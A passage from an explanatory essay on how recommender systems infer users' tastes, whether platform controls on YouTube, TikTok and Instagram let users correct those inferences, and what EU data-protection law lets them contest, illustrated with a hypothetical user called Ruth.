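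*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports what may be a real case of such a hidden error. In 2022 a large Chinese video platform tested short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random group of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. Instead of falling, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and people kept using the app more for weeks after the campaign ended.

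Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it rarely got evidence of its mistake. The researchers call this kind of feedback "self-censoring". The sleep reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the system began to recommend more celebrity content.

This explanation fits the data, but it treats extra viewing as proof of a taste that was already there. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, extra viewing at three in the morning could also mean that the system had found videos that were harder to stop watching. The celebrity videos may also have created some of the demand for them.

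How often exposure changes tastes is also uncertain. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item grew with each click and shrank each time they ignored it. The user's interests drifted towards extremes, and faster when the system had perfect information about them than when it had to learn them by trial and error, so a more accurate system is not always safer. But this result depends on the assumption that clicks strengthen interests, and the student who got sick of Disney posts on Instagram is one counterexample. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), real-world findings often conflict on whether recommendations narrow or widen what people consume.

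Asking Ruth may not uncover the error either, because people learn what they like partly from what they are shown. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this for things that people experience in combination. Suppose every kettlebell video contains equal amounts of exercise and jokes. Ruth thinks the exercise is worth three points to her and the jokes one, but the reverse is true. She expects four points from each video and gets four, so she has no reason to change her mind. A video with no jokes would surprise her, because she would expect three points and get one. Until she sees one, she will sincerely say that she watches for the exercise.

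### When the inference comes true

By spring, Ruth clicks on more kettlebell videos than chess videos and tells people that she is a gym person. Her behaviour and what she says about herself now both support the app's inference. The inference was wrong when the app made it, but to show this she would need evidence from before her tastes changed, such as an old viewing history from another service or a note of what she had wanted to watch. The app has no such evidence, because it never showed her any chess.

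She has probably also lost the motive to object, since the feed now suits her. Internalisation can't change a plain fact such as age. Ruth will still be 34 however many advertisements for 52-year-olds she sees, and she can still prove it.

A defender of the app could reasonably reply that nobody has been wronged in this case, because Ruth enjoys her hobby just as she might if a friend had suggested it. But the same reply would excuse any taste that a platform created, including one that made her lose money or sleep. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence of accuracy, because a platform that changed people's tastes to fit its mistakes might get fewer complaints than one that made the same mistakes and left their tastes alone.

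### Disputing a conclusion or getting a different one

If Ruth does object, the app may offer her a different feed without checking whether it was wrong about her. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better decision in future. Recourse often takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. For example, a rejected job applicant may learn that one more internship would have got them an interview. That is useful if the decision was sound, but if the software misread their CV, they need someone to correct the mistake instead.

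For Ruth, recourse might be a message telling her to skip the next twenty kettlebell videos if she wants fewer of them. This could work, but it leaves the effort to her. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposes measuring that effort as a "barrier-to-exit", which is how much a user has to do before the system registers that their preferences have changed. But even a very low barrier would not address Ruth's complaint that her preferences hadn't changed and the app had been wrong all along.

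A counterfactual explanation sometimes helps people contest a decision. An applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white has strong grounds for a complaint, but no advice they could follow. Huang and Grote point out that the explanations people need for a complaint mostly concern things they can't easily change, such as race or age, while recourse has to concern things they can. They suggest letting people ask a system several questions with a case worker's help. That may be worth the effort for a mortgage, but hardly for a feed of videos. For errors like Aisha's, they recommend the simpler step of showing people the record and asking whether it is right.

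Ruth could contest some inferences about her tastes in a similar way. If her nephew had borrowed her phone, she could say that he had watched the videos. If she watched the videos because a friend makes them, the record would be right but the usual conclusion wouldn't follow. Huang and Grote describe a comparable case, in which a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the model may be wrong about him even if it is right about most vegans.

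In other cases, Ruth may have only her word to offer. Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They are writing about decisions such as loans and hiring, but the distinction also works for tastes. If Ruth says she doesn't like kettlebell videos, that seems enough to start a review, because she knows things about her viewing that the system doesn't. Her word isn't a reason to delete the record that she watched sixty of them, but the company could stop treating that record as proof that she likes them, and note that she says she doesn't.

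## Whether platform controls let users correct an inference

The big platforms say that users can already correct an inference by pressing a button, without having to prove it wrong. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes new controls and builds on an earlier article meant to challenge "the myth that algorithms leave people powerless over the content they see". Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists settings for what people see, how they interact with other accounts and how long they spend on the apps. According to a YouTube help page quoted in *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (Lodewick, 2022), people can delete videos from their watch history or clear it entirely. TikTok lets users refresh the feed, filter out keywords and mark videos "Not interested".

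Companies have their own reasons to want this feedback. Meta (2022) called its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons "uniquely helpful" because people use them to state directly what they want. But Meta had far fewer button presses to train its model on than likes and other interactions, which supply billions of examples.

A platform control corrects an inference only if it changes the feed enough and the change lasts. Outside researchers can't look up what YouTube or TikTok has inferred about someone, so they measure what the app recommends after a user has objected.

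### Mozilla's test of YouTube

The largest such test is from 2022, so it describes the YouTube of four years ago. For *Does this button work?*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube one of three responses ("Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel"), removed the video from the watch history, or, in the control group, sent nothing.

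Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. If the two were too similar, Mozilla counted the pair as a bad recommendation. For example, one volunteer rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended one from the same channel about the scariest opening scenes.

Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs. Tubefilter (2022) reports the rates but wrongly describes them as shares of participants. In the control group, 39 per cent of the judged pairs were bad, compared with 22 per cent for "Don't recommend channel". The button therefore prevented (39 − 22)/39, or a little over two-fifths, of the bad recommendations. Mozilla's own figures for the share prevented are 43 per cent for that button, 29 per cent for removal from the watch history, 12 per cent for "Dislike" and 11 per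 cent for "Not interested".

The 39 per cent is higher than the typical rate because Mozilla used software to select pairs that were likely to be similar. Using a model, Mozilla estimated that the control group's rate across all recommendations was about 2.3 per cent. If Ruth rejected one kettlebell video and the button did nothing, about 23 of her next thousand recommendations would be too similar to it. If the best button works equally well on all recommendations, it would reduce that to about 13. Ruth could probably tolerate that many kettlebell videos, but someone trying to avoid war footage might not be able to tolerate the same rate.

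"Don't recommend channel" is worded as an instruction, so its effect is easier to judge than that of the other controls. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, reports that the rejected channel supplied about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1 per cent after people used this button. That is a big drop, but the button didn't block the channel completely. Some volunteers may have kept watching the channel after finding it through search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

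In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, YouTube objected that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". The company said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers.

The objection is partly fair, because someone who presses "Not interested" may be rejecting one bad video about a subject they enjoy, and Mozilla would still count the next good one as a failure. But if the buttons work as YouTube says, Ruth can't use them to correct the inference that she likes kettlebells. She can only reject kettlebell videos and channels one by one. Mozilla asked YouTube to explain this to users, for instance by saying that they may still see videos from similar channels after pressing "Don't recommend channel".

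### Simulated users with more patience

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a more favourable result with automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022 they ran 140 accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as right-wing American politics or atheism that is critical of religion, then used a single method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on each account's home page before and after.

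The table sets their results beside Mozilla's. The last column comes from a survey of American adults that Liu and colleagues also ran.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% | 56% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
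| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| "Dislike" on a video already watched | 12% (any "Dislike") | 45% | 94% (any "Dislike") |

"Not interested" ranked last in Mozilla's test and first in Liu and colleagues' test, probably in large part because the button was used differently. Liu and colleagues' automated accounts pressed it up to 40 times on one topic and never watched anything on that topic in between. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it whenever they chose, on any topic, and may have kept watching similar videos. The studies also used different measures. Mozilla looked for videos similar to a specific one the user had rejected, while Liu and colleagues counted every video from channels on the topic.

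The smaller differences between the buttons in the second test may not be meaningful, because each average covers only four topics, with five accounts per topic and ten recommendations per account. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by an average of 32 per cent. However, "Not interested" produced a statistically significant fall for all four topics.

After an account used "Don't recommend channel", nearly all the remaining videos on a topic came from channels it had not yet blocked. In the atheism test, atheism videos from unblocked channels still made up 22 per cent of the home page, and those from blocked channels made up 2 per cent. Ruth could block one kettlebell trainer after another and still see many kettlebell videos from other trainers.

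None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations shown beside a video. Liu and colleagues always checked these recommendations while playing the same video on the assigned topic, so YouTube may have been recommending videos similar to the one on screen. Mozilla also found that the controls worked less well there than on the home page. If Ruth wants fewer kettlebell videos, she should probably press "Not interested" repeatedly on the home page and avoid opening them.

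### What people believe the buttons do

That advice doesn't help people who have never noticed the button, who made up 44 per cent of the American adults surveyed. Convenience also matters. Volunteers with Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback 50 times per thousand videos watched, compared with 23 times for volunteers who had only YouTube's own menus. These figures exclude the heaviest users of feedback, because the results varied too much to be conclusive when they were included. Volunteers with the extra button didn't watch fewer videos. The difference in feedback supports Brown's point that people who ignore today's controls might still use better ones.

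People who use the buttons may also misjudge them. Users in the survey by Liu and colleagues rated "Don't recommend channel" at 4.10 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" at 3.42, although "Not interested" was more effective in the simulation. Perhaps users notice more easily that a channel has gone than that a topic has become rarer.

Mozilla's experiment found that all four YouTube controls had some effect, so its comparison of them to pedestrian-crossing buttons that don't affect the lights is too harsh. A button could satisfy people even if it did nothing, but the comparison isn't evidence of that, and many of Mozilla's volunteers were unhappy with the controls. According to a Mozilla press release reposted by Slashdot, 39.3 per cent of those surveyed said that the controls had no impact on their recommendations, and another 23 per cent reported mixed results.

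Mozilla's control group would have been ideal for testing whether people value the chance to object more than the result, because their button did nothing. If they had been as satisfied with it as the other volunteers were with working buttons, that would have suggested they do. But Mozilla compared only the groups' recommendations. Until someone compares satisfaction too, a company's report that users like its controls isn't good evidence that the controls work.

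### Skipping and "Not interested" on TikTok

The YouTube tests compare different people or different automated accounts. In their 2026 audit of TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found a way to compare accounts with the same history. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the viewing data it sent to the company. By sending the same data from new accounts, they created "clones" that TikTok treated as if they had watched the same videos. In a check with cooking videos, the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the clones' feeds from the original's.

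The study covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. By the end of the phase, it had seen 89 videos on its topic if that was cooking or betting, and 76 if it was fitness. An account that skipped everything saw 17 videos on cooking and three each on fitness and betting.

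In the second phase, clones of this account tried to get rid of the topic. Some skipped every video. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". A language model classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions and hashtags. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true numbers for cooking are probably somewhat higher.

The clearest effect sizes come from a preliminary test with cooking.

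| What the accounts did | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping videos roughly halved the amount of cooking content in the feed, and pressing "Not interested" cut it by 84 per cent, to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from that of a feed that had never been personalised. The accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button evidently affected recommendations more than the viewing did.

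"Not interested" did significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 full runs and about as well in the other five. So Ruth can correct her feed to a considerable extent, at least if she is as persistent as the accounts, which never missed a video. The accounts also had no other interests, but Kaplan and colleagues point out that real users might find something else to watch while getting rid of a topic, which could help push it out.

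### When a topic comes back

In the third phase, some accounts kept rejecting the topic while others started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues call it a "relapse" if an account that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than its counterpart that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
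| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers probably missed cases where a rejected topic came back less strongly, because they required 99 per cent confidence and each comparison involved two accounts with 200 videos each. If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw ten videos on it, the other would have needed to see about 25 for the difference to count.

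A relapse may not be a failure, because these accounts watched every video on the topic that appeared. If Ruth had given up cooking videos in January but was watching every one in March, most people would conclude that she had changed her mind. A system that ignored this would repeat Instagram's mistake with the former Disney fan, who kept getting Disney posts after she had lost interest.

But suppose Ruth had marked 40 betting videos "Not interested" because she was trying to stop gambling. She wants to stop wanting to watch them, and she pressed the button so that the app would help her on days when she was tempted. If the app interprets her viewing on one of those days as a change of mind, it fails her when she most needs help. The viewing data could look the same as in the cooking case.

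The experiment doesn't show how easily this happens, because the accounts watched everything on the topic for a whole phase. It would be useful to know what happens after only three or ten betting videos.

A platform could deal with both cases by asking the user. After Ruth watched a few betting videos, the app could remind her that she had asked not to see them and ask whether she still felt that way. It could also follow her earlier request until she withdrew it, whatever she watched in the meantime. Meta has built something close to this.

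### A list of interests that users can edit

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" is an interest profile that users can edit. Social Media Today reported its launch to all American users of Reels, Instagram's short videos, and says that tapping an interest brings up examples of the videos it covers. Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that it reached the main feed in June 2026. Facebook has a version too, and Hutchinson (2026) says in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that its users can also type what they want to see into a chatbot.

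*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the list, also called CLEAR, and reports how well it works. The researchers work for Meta and are evaluating their own product, but they have data from randomised experiments on Instagram that no outsider could run.

To build the list, CLEAR first uses a language model to read a condensed record of Ruth's recent activity and propose interests in ordinary words, such as "kettlebell workouts". The system then searches her history for activity that supports each proposal and drops any proposal with fewer than three supporting events. It also removes near-duplicates. If the same videos support both "kettlebell workouts" and "home strength training", one is probably redundant for Ruth, even if they would be separate interests for somebody else. Finally, it applies Meta's content policies, ranks the remaining interests and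 shows her the top ones.

If Ruth removes "kettlebell workouts", the system stores her decision separately from its inferences and gives it precedence until she changes it. Otherwise, the language model might infer the same interest again after she lingers on a kettlebell video the next day. Inferred interests can expire when the evidence for them fades, but her additions and removals don't.

This suits someone trying to stop gambling, but it is a drawback for anyone whose tastes change. If Ruth takes up kettlebells seriously next year, she may have to remember that she once removed them from a list.

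Interests that users add, unlike those the system infers, need no supporting activity. If Ruth adds "chess", the system starts looking for chess videos straight away, so she can get them even if the app has underestimated her interest and therefore never shown her any.

### How accurate the list is

Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to judge the interests on their own lists. About 88.5 per cent of the 7,261 ratings were "accurate". The researchers didn't mix in interests from a stranger's profile, so we can't tell how much of this agreement reflects what the system had learnt about each person.

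The reasons people gave for rejecting the rest are more informative. About 835 ratings were rejections.

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Had viewed such content without being interested in it | 41% |
| The interest was temporary | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

The most common reason is that the app mistakes attention for interest, as Ruth's might when she stops at a kettlebell video because it catches her eye. The check against her history can't prevent this, because she did watch the videos. It can only detect interests that the language model invented or exaggerated. Only Ruth can say that she wasn't interested, and the list at least gives her a place to do so.

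The check also makes the list shorter. In a separate comparison against profiles written by a language model, requiring three supporting events raised the share of listed interests that matched the profiles from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent, but lowered the share of the profiles' interests that appeared in the list from 46.2 to 28.7 per cent. A short list of safe guesses will please people who check it for errors, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know everything the system has inferred.

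### What happens after an edit

Adding interests worked well. Among people who watched more than ten further videos on the day they added interests, the average user got at least one matching video that day for 79.6 per cent of the interests they added. A separate AI model watched a sample of the videos and judged 87.2 per cent of those shown for an added interest to be on topic.

Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. If Ruth adds "cooking", she may well see a cooking video that day whatever the system does. To measure the system's contribution, Guo and colleagues ran an ablation: they randomly divided users into five groups and switched off one more part of the system for each successive group.

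| Part switched off | Fall in the share of added interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Extra weight in the ranking | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places near the top of the feed | 11.1 percentage points |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 percentage points |
| All of them | 33.5 percentage points |

The researchers also switched off the filters for unwanted topics, which made no measurable difference to additions. The figure for each part depends partly on the order in which the parts were switched off, since removing the search first might have made the others look less important. The order doesn't affect the total. Subtracting 33.5 points from 79.6 suggests that somewhat under half of added interests would have got a match by chance, though the two figures use slightly different definitions. Adding interests to "Your Algorithm" therefore has a real effect.

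Users "liked" 11.55 per cent of the videos shown for interests they had added, compared with 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations. But they skipped the videos for added interests slightly more often and spent about 10 per cent less time on each. Perhaps people ask for things they think they should enjoy, or perhaps the system finds less engaging videos when it has only a topic to go on. Either way, ranking by viewing time alone would tend to push out the videos people had asked for, which may be one reason the system reserves places for them.

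Correcting a wrong inference usually means removing an interest, and the evidence on removal is weaker. Meta's existing filter removes only videos in the same cluster as the unwanted topic, so similar videos from other clusters can get through. In a randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues added a step that moved such videos down the ranking. This reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared in people's recommendations by 11.8 per cent on the same day, 21.8 per cent after a week, 15.3 per cent after two weeks and 24 per cent after four.

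These reductions are relative to the existing filter, and Guo and colleagues don't say how often removed interests reappeared with that filter. If half of them were still reappearing after four weeks, a 24 per cent reduction would leave 38 in every hundred. If only a tenth were, it would leave about eight. Ruth would call the first a broken control and the second a fairly good one, and the published figures are consistent with both. Meta must know the rate, because it needed that rate to calculate the reductions.

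So Ruth's list may stay corrected while kettlebell videos still appear in her feed. Each time she opens "Your Algorithm", she will see that "kettlebell workouts" is gone and may assume the correction worked. If she keeps seeing the videos, she can't easily tell whether her correction had no effect, the system has classified them under another topic, or it is showing them because a friend posted them.

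### The part of the profile that stays hidden

"Your Algorithm" shows only some of the interests that CLEAR uses, and even the full set doesn't cover everything people do on the app. In one evaluation, the system matched only 54.4 per cent of the events in people's histories to an interest it had kept. The other events may be stray taps and videos of no lasting importance, but they remain in the history, and the main recommender can still learn from them.

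That recommender still works with the long lists of numbers described earlier. Guo and colleagues say that CLEAR adds a readable layer to it and does not expose everything inside. When Ruth removes "kettlebell workouts", she changes that layer without resetting the numbers that made kettlebells a good match for her, so the recommender may still favour weightlifting, protein powder or whatever else kettlebell viewers tend to watch. To avoid recommendations based on those numbers, she would need a feed that uses no profile, which European law obliges the largest platforms to offer.

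The most sensitive inferences are probably among the hardest to see. CLEAR marks each interest for sensitivity and checks it against Meta's policies before adding it to the profile. This is sensible because other people may see the list. But users can't remove a label that never appears, and the numbers behind the recommendations may still carry the same information. Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after a run of recommendations, might have seen some television genres on such a list and nothing about sexuality.

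Within these limits, "Your Algorithm" comes closer to letting people correct an inference than any of the buttons on YouTube or TikTok. Ruth can read a specific claim about her tastes and reject it, and the system stores her rejection. In one way this is better than being able to contest the claim, because the system accepts her rejection without requiring evidence. But it is still a control, and nobody has to tell her why the system inferred that she liked kettlebells or whether it has stopped acting on that inference. If the system rejects an interest she types in, it displays an error message.

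### Describing oneself in the system's terms

König objects that people who edit a profile have to describe themselves in the system's terms. Ruth can remove "kettlebell workouts" or add "chess", but her preference may not be about a topic. She might like kettlebell videos in the morning and regret them at midnight, enjoy only her friend's videos, or want less of everything. To use the list, she has to turn these wishes into subjects she likes or doesn't like, which is how the recommender already represented her.

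The objection is strongest against fixed menus, such as a profile that offers only "male" and "female". It is weaker against CLEAR, which accepts interests in the user's own words, and weaker still against Facebook's chatbot. But CLEAR still converts what users type into a standard form that it can match to videos. If someone wrote "running, but not while my mother is ill", the system would have to turn that into something like "running" or "not running", losing a reason that matters a great deal to her.

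Some research systems go further and base their recommendations on a written description of the user. In the system presented in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI models describe each item from its picture, sound or film trailer, then write a short summary of everything a person has chosen. The person can rewrite the summary, and the recommender can work from the new version alone. Recommendations are more accurate when the system also uses numbers learnt from the person's history, so there is still some trade-off between readability and accuracy.

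Even this system relies on existing tags. Öncel and colleagues trained it to connect the text with tags such as film genres, clothing colours and musical styles. They tested it by having a language model add or remove one tagged concept at a time and checking whether the recommendations changed to match. This is a reasonable test of whether the software responds to edits, but it doesn't show whether people could use it to say what they want, because no people did the editing and every edit was about something the tags already covered.

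A platform can also choose terms that suit its own interests. When Instagram brought "Your Algorithm" to its main feed in June 2026, Bell noted that users could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Ruth could therefore ask for more posts about chess, but not for more of her cousin's posts about the baby. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reported that new experiments with the feature still left out some of users' biggest requests.

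## Whether the law lets users contest an inference

Platform controls can change a feed without requiring the platform to answer the user, but European law sometimes requires an answer. Suppose Ruth lives in Amsterdam and suspects that her app has listed her as interested in losing weight because she watched kettlebell videos. She isn't trying to lose weight, and she wants to see what the app has inferred, correct it, and stop the app from using it.

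Ruth's main legal tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, which is any information that relates to an identifiable person. It has no separate rules for inferences, so her rights over them depend largely on how the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has interpreted the general rules.

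### Seeing the inference

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Ruth can ask the company for a copy of her personal data. The company normally has a month to reply and can't charge her. But it is unclear whether a conclusion the company drew about her counts as her personal data.

In YS and Others (2014), decided under an older law with a similar definition of personal data, people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal document in which an official had set out the facts of their case and analysed how the law applied to them. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, which an applicant can't do with a legal analysis. A platform could similarly argue that an inference about a user is not personal data.

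The Court took a broader view in Nowak (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted his script back. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. Information qualifies if it relates to the person through its content, purpose or effect.

The Court has never overruled YS, but a label such as "interested in weight loss" seems much closer to an examiner's comment than to a legal analysis. The label assesses Ruth, and the company uses it to decide how to treat her, so she should be able to get it.

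Ruth will have more trouble with the rest of her profile, which is mostly numbers. A vector that describes her probably counts as her personal data too, but she would learn nothing from a copy of it. If she asked the company to put the vector into words, the company would have to draw a new inference about her, perhaps one it had never used.

### Correcting the label

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Nowak shows that this right may do little to change an assessment. The Court said that a candidate can't use it to correct wrong answers after the exam, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to record what someone knew on the day, and wrong answers record that accurately. The script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed it up with another candidate's, or if the comments didn't match what the examiner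 thought.

If Ruth's nephew borrowed her phone and watched the videos, the record is wrong about her, as a mixed-up script would be, and the company should correct it. If she watched them herself, the outcome depends on what the label means. It is false if it means "is trying to lose weight", and Ruth knows her own intentions better than the company does, but it may well be true if it means "is more likely than average to watch weight-loss videos". The company decides what the label is for, so it can choose the meaning that is harder to dispute.

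Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a prediction isn't necessarily inaccurate if it doesn't come true. In their example, a computer at a doctor's surgery puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The profile only gives a probability, so it could be correct even if he never develops the disease. The authorities say he can still add a statement to the record, which Article 16 of the GDPR allows when data are incomplete.

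Ruth could also put her side on the record by adding a statement that she watches kettlebell videos for strength training and has no interest in losing weight. But the GDPR doesn't specify how a ranking model should take such a statement into account, and a company might store it without using it.

She has a stronger temporary remedy under Article 18, which lets her demand that the company stop using disputed data for most purposes while it checks whether the data is accurate. The company can finish checking a date of birth by looking at a document, but there is no agreed standard for when a taste is wrong, so it isn't clear what the company would check or when it would be done.

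### Stopping the company from using it

Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data. When the data is used for advertising, Ruth doesn't have to show that the label is wrong or give any reason. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests" to target her, she has an "unconditional right to object", according to draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. If the company relies on her consent instead, she can withdraw it.

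Personalisation of the feed is harder to contest, because her rights depend on the company's legal justification for it. If the company relies on her consent, she can again withdraw it. If it relies on its legitimate interests, she can object only on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. If it says it needs the data to perform its contract with her, she has no right to object.

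In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court made the contract argument harder to use. It said that personalised content may be useful to a social network's users but doesn't appear necessary for providing the network, though it left the German court that referred the case to verify this.

Having to give grounds may also mean that Ruth must tell the company something far more private than the mildly embarrassing inference she wants removed. If she objects to a weight-loss label, saying that she is recovering from an eating disorder would give the company a strong reason to stop using it, but saying that the videos bore her probably wouldn't.

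### Inferences about sensitive facts

People have more protection when an inference is about their health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or another of the "special categories" in Article 9. Companies may not use such data unless a specific exception applies, and for a recommender the obvious exception is explicit consent.

In OT (2022), the Court held that publishing data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, through comparison or deduction, counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain officials and heads of public bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These included the name of the person's spouse or partner, which isn't sensitive in itself but could reveal the person's sexual orientation.

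As the draft guidelines note, the Court held in the 2023 Meta case that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is true or whether the company was trying to obtain it. If a service infers from the series Ellie House watches that she is bisexual, it needs a legal exception whether or not she is. She doesn't have to prove anything about herself, which avoids the main weakness of the right to correction.

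It is unclear how far this reaches. The label "Interested in weight loss" might reveal something about Ruth's health, or it might only describe her viewing. A classifier may be able to recover someone's religion from the numbers in a vector, even if nobody at the company has ever tried. In OT, any reader of the website could make the deduction, which is different from finding a correlation hidden in a model. If every such correlation counted, almost any recommender would be processing sensitive data about almost everyone.

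That would be hard to comply with. The EDPB's (2026) report on its consultation on the draft describes a similar complaint from one respondent, who argued that applying Article 9 to incidental data could get in the way of removing harmful content. But a narrow reading would reward companies for not finding out what their models had learnt.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The GDPR's only right to contest a decision is in Article 22. The article covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own point of view, and to contest the decision. The buttons on YouTube and TikTok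 don't offer this kind of process.

The Court interpreted "decision" broadly in SCHUFA (2023). A lender had turned down a loan application after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender ["draws strongly"](Arthur Cox) on it.

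Otherwise nobody could be made to explain a person's score, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment didn't settle how much of the logic a company must reveal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the credit agency sent her information that showed her credit standing as very good, the opposite of what the phone company had been told.

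The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A formula alone wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it, and the agency couldn't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, the kind Huang and Grote think suits recourse better than contesting.

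The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't refuse access on that ground alone. It must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

The process can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed her more information, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling in February 2025. Few people would do this over a phone contract, and even fewer over the videos a recommender shows them.

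### Whether a feed affects people significantly

All this matters for Ruth only if showing her a video can count as a significant decision. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, say that this "cannot be excluded", notably when the consequences for the person are serious. The 2025 draft gave housing and job recommendations as examples. If a site never shows someone the better-paid vacancies, they lose opportunities without knowing it.

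One kettlebell video has no such consequence, but six months of them might. The draft highlighted recommendations with a prolonged effect on people, or a significant effect on their behaviour or choices. A feed could meet that description if recommendations change how people see themselves, but usually won't if they mostly reflect existing tastes. The legal answer therefore depends partly on the same disputed evidence as the two views of why people accept inferences, and that evidence is too weak for Ruth to prove that her feed changed her.

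Someone with a gambling problem would have a better case. For advertisements, the draft listed factors such as how intrusive the profiling is, whether it follows people across websites, and whether it exploits knowledge of their vulnerabilities. The last factor would apply well to a system that recommends betting videos to someone because it has inferred that they can't resist them.

Companies objected to this part of the draft. Meta accused the Board of "misapplying Article 22 GDPR to ordinary recommender system operations". Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 responses to the consultation, and some argued that a restrictive reading would put innovation at risk. Civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. The Board kept open the possibility that Article 22 could apply to recommender systems, but made clear that not all of them pose risks.

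Meta has a point about ordinary feeds, because a right to have a person review each of the thousands of choices an app makes about Ruth every day would be absurd. The Board's wording doesn't require this, since it covers only cases with serious consequences. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has yet to decide whether a feed can qualify as such a case.

### Two proposals for a stronger right

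Two pairs of legal scholars have proposed ways to fill these gaps. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that companies' inferences about people are "economy class" personal data because European law protects them much less than the data people hand over.

Under their proposal, a company would have to justify a high-risk inference before using it. It would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences that seemed unreasonable.

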